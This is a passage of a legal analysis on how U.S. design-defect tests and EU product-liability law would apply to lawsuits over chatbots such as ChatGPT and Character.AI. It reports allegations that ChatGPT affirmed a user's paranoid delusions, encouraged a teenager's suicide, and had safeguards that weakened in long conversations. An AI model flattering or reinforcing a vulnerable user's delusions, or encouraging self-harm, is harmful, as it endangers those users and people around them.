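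| Modified consumer expectations | 2 | Connecticut, Oregon |
| Risk-utility with a required alternative design | 16 | South: Alabama, Georgia, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina, Texas, West Virginia; Midwest: Iowa, Michigan, Minnesota, Ohio, Wisconsin; Northeast: Maine, Massachusetts; and the District of Columbia |
| The same, except for firearms | 1 | North Carolina |
| Other risk-utility tests or close equivalents | 4 | Delaware, Montana, New Hampshire, New Mexico |
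| Both tests available to the plaintiff | 7 | Alaska, Hawaii, New York, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Washington |
| Test depends on the complexity of the case or the type of defect | 6 | Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida, Maryland, New Jersey |
| Test depends on the evidence, or no fixed test | 2 | Illinois, Missouri |

California still divided its cases this way in March 2026, when its Court of Appeal ruled against Mallory Harcourt.

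Two of the survey's entries need correcting. Contrary to Clune's account, *Bifolck* does not require an alternative design in almost every case. The judges predicted that most plaintiffs would choose to offer one because jurors find such arguments persuasive, but they kept a separate route for plaintiffs who have none. Since *Bifolck* renamed the modified test, Connecticut also fits better among the states that offer both tests, with consumer expectations reserved for a few kinds of case.

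Clune also describes *Cavanaugh*, a 2020 decision by a Florida intermediate appellate court, as overruling *Aubin* and requiring the risk-utility test in complex cases. But an intermediate court cannot overrule the state's supreme court. *Cavanaugh* can guide Florida judges on questions that *Aubin* left open, but they must follow *Aubin* where the two conflict. Florida's classification in the table is therefore less certain than California's.

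### Why the counts disagree

Supporters and opponents of requiring plaintiffs to prove an alternative design have both claimed that most states agree with them. In 1997 Katz found that most states did not require this proof, and cited a lawyer who thought the Restatement's reporters had overstated their case when they claimed that eighteen states did. By 2016 Zarella saw a consensus that plaintiffs generally need to prove an alternative design.

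The counts differ partly because they measure different things. Under Clune's categories, 37 of the 51 jurisdictions weigh risks against benefits in at least some design cases, but only 23 require an alternative design in all or nearly all cases. A lawyer can therefore cite the larger number as evidence that risk-utility has prevailed, or the smaller one as evidence that section 2(b) has not.

Some states are also hard to classify. In five of the six that combine consumer expectations with a required alternative design, a judge may dismiss a claim for lack of an alternative, but the jury instructions cover consumer expectations. In Wyoming, the jury instructions require an alternative design, but case law applies the consumer expectations test. The Connecticut Supreme Court counted Montana among the states that had rejected the Restatement (Third), whereas Clune describes Montana's test as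 consisting entirely of factors about alternative designs. The Connecticut court decided that an exact count was not worth attempting, partly because lawyers could not agree whether to classify states by what courts say or by how parties argue their cases.

The reporters' position looks stronger if judged by how parties argue their cases. In 2020 Twerski, one of the two reporters, looked at states that use only the consumer expectations test. According to Clune, he found that plaintiffs almost always offered an alternative design even though they didn't have to. This suggests that formally requiring one would change little in most cases that courts hear.

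The pattern in reported appeals is weaker evidence that requiring an alternative design would be harmless. Plaintiffs may offer one because it helps persuade jurors, which doesn't mean a claim without one deserves to fail. In *Tincher*, the Pennsylvania judges added that reported appeals are a poor sample because they tend to involve narrow or unsettled questions. If courts turned the pattern into a rule, later surveys would find only cases that satisfied it.

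Under the requirement in section 2(b), a defendant can also win before trial if the plaintiff's proof of a reasonable alternative design is incomplete. The Connecticut Supreme Court observed that manufacturers in the state had seldom challenged the adequacy of a proposed alternative before trial, because plaintiffs could win without proving that it was reasonable.

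## Which test a claim over an AI system would face

These design tests will apply to a claim over an AI system only if the court treats the system as a product. The test will then depend on which state's law governs the claim. Courts are now considering both questions in lawsuits over chatbots.

### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have usually refused to apply strict liability to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two mushroom hunters who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the information in a book is not a product, though it suggested in passing that software might be. Both sides in a lawsuit over a chatbot can cite that opinion, because a chatbot is software that produces words.

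The first important ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let Garcia's product liability claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

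Her distinction works well for a missing age check, which a company can add without changing what any character tells a user. It works less well when a chatbot agrees with a user's delusions, because the harm comes from words that may result from training that rewarded agreeable answers. The plaintiff will accurately call this a design defect, and the company will just as accurately call it expression.

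Carolyn Kuhl, a California trial judge, was less receptive to a similar argument about social media. In the *Social Media Cases* (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2023), she dismissed strict product liability claims against the platforms but let negligence claims proceed. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the technology is different, since social media mostly carries what other people post while a chatbot generates its own replies. If a judge followed her anyway, plaintiffs would have to prove that the company designed its chatbot carelessly, not just that the chatbot fell short of consumers' expectations.

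The company may also claim free speech protection. Conway declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has since raised the defence in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026 the widow of one victim argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

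### Which state's law governs?

OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, so people injured elsewhere often sue it in California. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida man who blames ChatGPT for delaying his treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) profiles a father in Lebanon whose fifteen-year-old son died.

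A California court may apply another state's law. If a party asks it to, the judge checks whether the two states' laws differ and whether each state has an interest in applying its own. If the laws differ and both states have an interest, the judge chooses the law of the state whose interest would be harmed more if the court applied the other state's law. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), California's supreme court applied Oklahoma law to a California resident's asbestos claim because the exposure had happened in Oklahoma. Oklahoma law barred the claim, which California law would have allowed.

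Federal courts follow the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit. Florida judges usually start with the law of the place of injury, so Florida law will probably govern the university shooting. The applicable design test is still unclear because *Aubin* and *Cavanaugh* conflict.

### How plaintiffs plead

Lawyers can delay choosing a test by pleading a claim under more than one. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, killed himself in April 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they argue that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then encourage his suicide. They also argue that a consumer would not expect its safety features to "degrade" in normal use.

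Under the risk-utility test, the Raines rely on safeguards that OpenAI had already built. ChatGPT once refused to discuss self-harm, and it still blocked requests that would infringe copyright. The parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. This is strong evidence if they can prove it, because a company can't easily call a design impossible after selling it. However, they will have to reconcile their dates, because they say in their account of the facts that OpenAI replaced the refusal rule in May 2024, but in their design claim that it removed the rule in February 2025.

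Many similar claims are now in the same court. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve ChatGPT cases, over the Raines' opposition. He also paused challenges to the complaints until a judge took charge of all twelve. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more San Francisco suits in October. On 1 December, KQED reported that the families were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

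Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the Florida State shooting, sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida. Her complaint pleads both tests in almost the same words as the Raines' complaint. OpenAI moved to dismiss, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The two sides were still arguing in October.

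### One killing under several tests

In August 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his eighty-three-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in their home in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT's replies affirmed his delusions and expanded them into conspiracies against him.

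Soelberg's own estate filed a separate federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, over his suicide. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the case. He reasoned that a finding about whether the chatbot encouraged violence against others might not settle whether it encouraged self-harm. His April 2026 ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

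Both estates also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which suggests that their lawyers expect California law to govern. Neither Murphy's order nor Seeborg's ruling concerned choice of law. OpenAI could ask for Connecticut law because Adams lived and died there. The bank could answer that OpenAI designed the chatbot in California, and that Connecticut has little reason to protect a Californian company from a Connecticut resident's estate. The bank's argument seems better, but it is not certain to succeed, because the court in *McCann* recognised a state's interest in protecting outside companies that do business within its borders.

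The requirements below are what the bank would have to prove under each test, not a prediction of how a court will rule. Under every test, the bank would also have to show that the design helped cause the killing, even though Soelberg committed it.

| Test | What the bank would have to prove | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California: consumer expectations | ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary users expect, in a way their everyday experience lets them judge | Chat logs and ordinary use of chatbots |
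| California: risk-utility | The design caused the death; OpenAI must then prove that its benefits outweighed its risks | Chat logs and psychiatric testimony |
| Connecticut: consumer expectation | A malfunction, a violation of a safety law or a broken express promise | Failed safeguards and OpenAI's public statements |
| Connecticut: risk-utility with an alternative | A feasible design would have reduced or avoided the harm | Engineers, and other versions of ChatGPT |
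| Connecticut: manifestly unreasonable design | The risks so clearly exceeded the usefulness that an informed consumer would not buy it | Data on how often, and how badly, the chatbot harms people |
| Section 2(b) | The risk was foreseeable, and omitting a reasonable alternative made ChatGPT not reasonably safe | Engineers, and OpenAI's internal records |
| Classic consumer expectations | ChatGPT was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would contemplate | Chat logs, marketing and warnings |

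In California, the bank could argue that anyone who has used a chatbot knows it shouldn't tell a frightened man that his mother is trying to kill him. But the Court of Appeal rejected a similar appeal to common sense in a case where Mallory Harcourt's toddler drove the family Tesla into her. Judging how a chatbot should respond to a delusional person over hundreds of hours seems even further from everyday experience, so under the limit set in *Soule*, a judge might well not let the jury use the consumer expectations test. The risk-utility test looks safer for the bank, especially since OpenAI would have to justify the design.

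Connecticut's consumer expectation test fits poorly unless the bank can show a malfunction or a broken promise. The Raines allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", and a plaintiff who argues this can't easily claim that it malfunctioned. OpenAI's explanation may help the bank more. According to the Raines, the company has blamed safeguards that weaken during long conversations, which sounds much more like a malfunction.

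The bank would therefore probably rely on Connecticut's risk-utility test and propose an alternative design. It could also argue that the existing design is manifestly unreasonable, but ChatGPT's usefulness to hundreds of millions of people would count heavily against that argument. The bank might respond by defining the product narrowly, as a chatbot that remembers a user's delusions and has no effective safeguard against reinforcing them. A jury would then probably compare it with a chatbot that has such a safeguard, so the bank would again be relying on an alternative design.

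Section 2(b) would require much the same engineering evidence, plus proof of foreseeability. The bank would need to show that OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of risk, though not this particular killing. Evidence about suicide might not be enough. On the warning claims, Seeborg similarly noted that OpenAI's knowledge of the risk to Soelberg might differ from its knowledge of the risk to his mother. Under Connecticut's strict liability rule, the bank would not need to prove foreseeability.

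If Adams had lived in a state that uses the classic test, such as Vermont, and that state's law applied, the bank might not need an engineer. It would need to persuade jurors that ordinary users do not contemplate this danger.

### What ordinary users expect, and what warnings tell them

People have used ChatGPT only since November 2022, and OpenAI has changed it repeatedly. Someone who saw it refuse to discuss self-harm in 2023 might reasonably have expected a refusal in 2025, but a newer user would not have had that experience. Lawyers for the first group of coordinated cases note that OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025. Most jurors will therefore know roughly what a chatbot does, but far fewer will have seen one talk to someone in a mental health crisis.

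OpenAI also tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and under a literal reading of comment i, it could argue that this warning makes harmful errors an obvious danger. That argument is stronger for a wrong date than for months of encouragement to distrust one's family. The Raines likewise argue that ordinary consumers would not expect emotional dependency or suicide instructions from a product sold with built-in safeguards.

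Publicity from the lawsuits may make the problem worse. If everyone comes to know that chatbots can reinforce delusions, later victims will find it harder to win under the classic test, even if the companies change nothing. Under the Restatement (Third), a seller must still adopt a reasonable safer design when a warning would leave a significant risk.

### Harm to people who never used the system

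A warning on Soelberg's screen could hardly have protected his mother. Section 402A left open whether bystanders could recover, but California's supreme court allowed them to in 1969. It reasoned that bystanders may deserve more protection than buyers, because buyers can at least inspect a product and choose a safer one.

Some doubt remains about whose expectations count. If jurors consider only what users know, someone who never accepted a danger could lose a claim because users accepted it. The risk-utility test handles this better because it counts harm to other people directly. That matters for Joshi's case and for the seven families of Canadian shooting victims who sued OpenAI in California in April (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*).

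### What counts as an alternative design?

A plaintiff could propose a different model, a different training method or a safeguard added around the existing model. The safeguard will usually be easiest to prove. Like the interlock missing from David Mettinger's deli slicer, it is something the company can add without rebuilding the product.

If a plaintiff proposes a different model as the alternative design, the company can object that it is a different product, much as the New York court treated light cigarettes as no substitute for regular ones. The plaintiff can weaken this objection by choosing another version of the same chatbot. Proposing a new training method is harder still. The plaintiff would have to show that the method makes the model less likely to reinforce delusions without making it too much worse in other ways, and few plaintiffs can afford to train a large model to find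 out. Evidence from the company's own experiments or later models could show this instead.

Safeguards also have drawbacks, including false alarms. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of every million conversations involve a real crisis, and that the software classifies 99.8% of both crisis and ordinary conversations correctly. It would catch almost all of the 100 crises but also flag about 2,000 ordinary conversations, or roughly twenty false flags for every correct one.

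The safeguard could still be reasonable. Interrupting 100 dangerous conversations may justify ending 2,000 harmless ones, and showing a crisis line would burden users even less than ending the conversation. But the jury couldn't decide from the accuracy figure alone. It would also need to know how often crises occur, what the safeguard does when it detects one and how much harm that prevents.

In an October 2025 post reproduced in the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this made it less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. A plaintiff could cite the post to show that tighter restrictions were feasible, while OpenAI could cite it to show that they made the product worse for many users.

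Engineers could test a proposed safeguard by feeding Soelberg's messages to a modified chatbot. This is easier than repeating a car crash, if the court gives them access to the version he used. But the test would soon become speculative. If the modified chatbot had challenged his first delusion, he might have calmed down, argued or stopped using it, and his later messages would have been different.

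### What legislation would change

Congress could settle nationwide whether AI software is a product, so plaintiffs would no longer depend on each court's view. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people bring federal product liability claims for harm the systems cause.

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Its recitals exclude information as such, including the content of e-books and media files. European courts may therefore have to distinguish between a chatbot's design and its words, as Conway did.

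Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Judges apply this consumer expectations test by considering what the public at large may legitimately demand, so a particular user's low expectations don't decide the case. They must also consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning and the needs of its intended users. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after the sale, as it does with a chatbot it continues to update, judges can take later changes into account.

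The directive also deals with some of the problems that American plaintiffs face. Under its recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company may rebut either presumption. A claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design, and the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.
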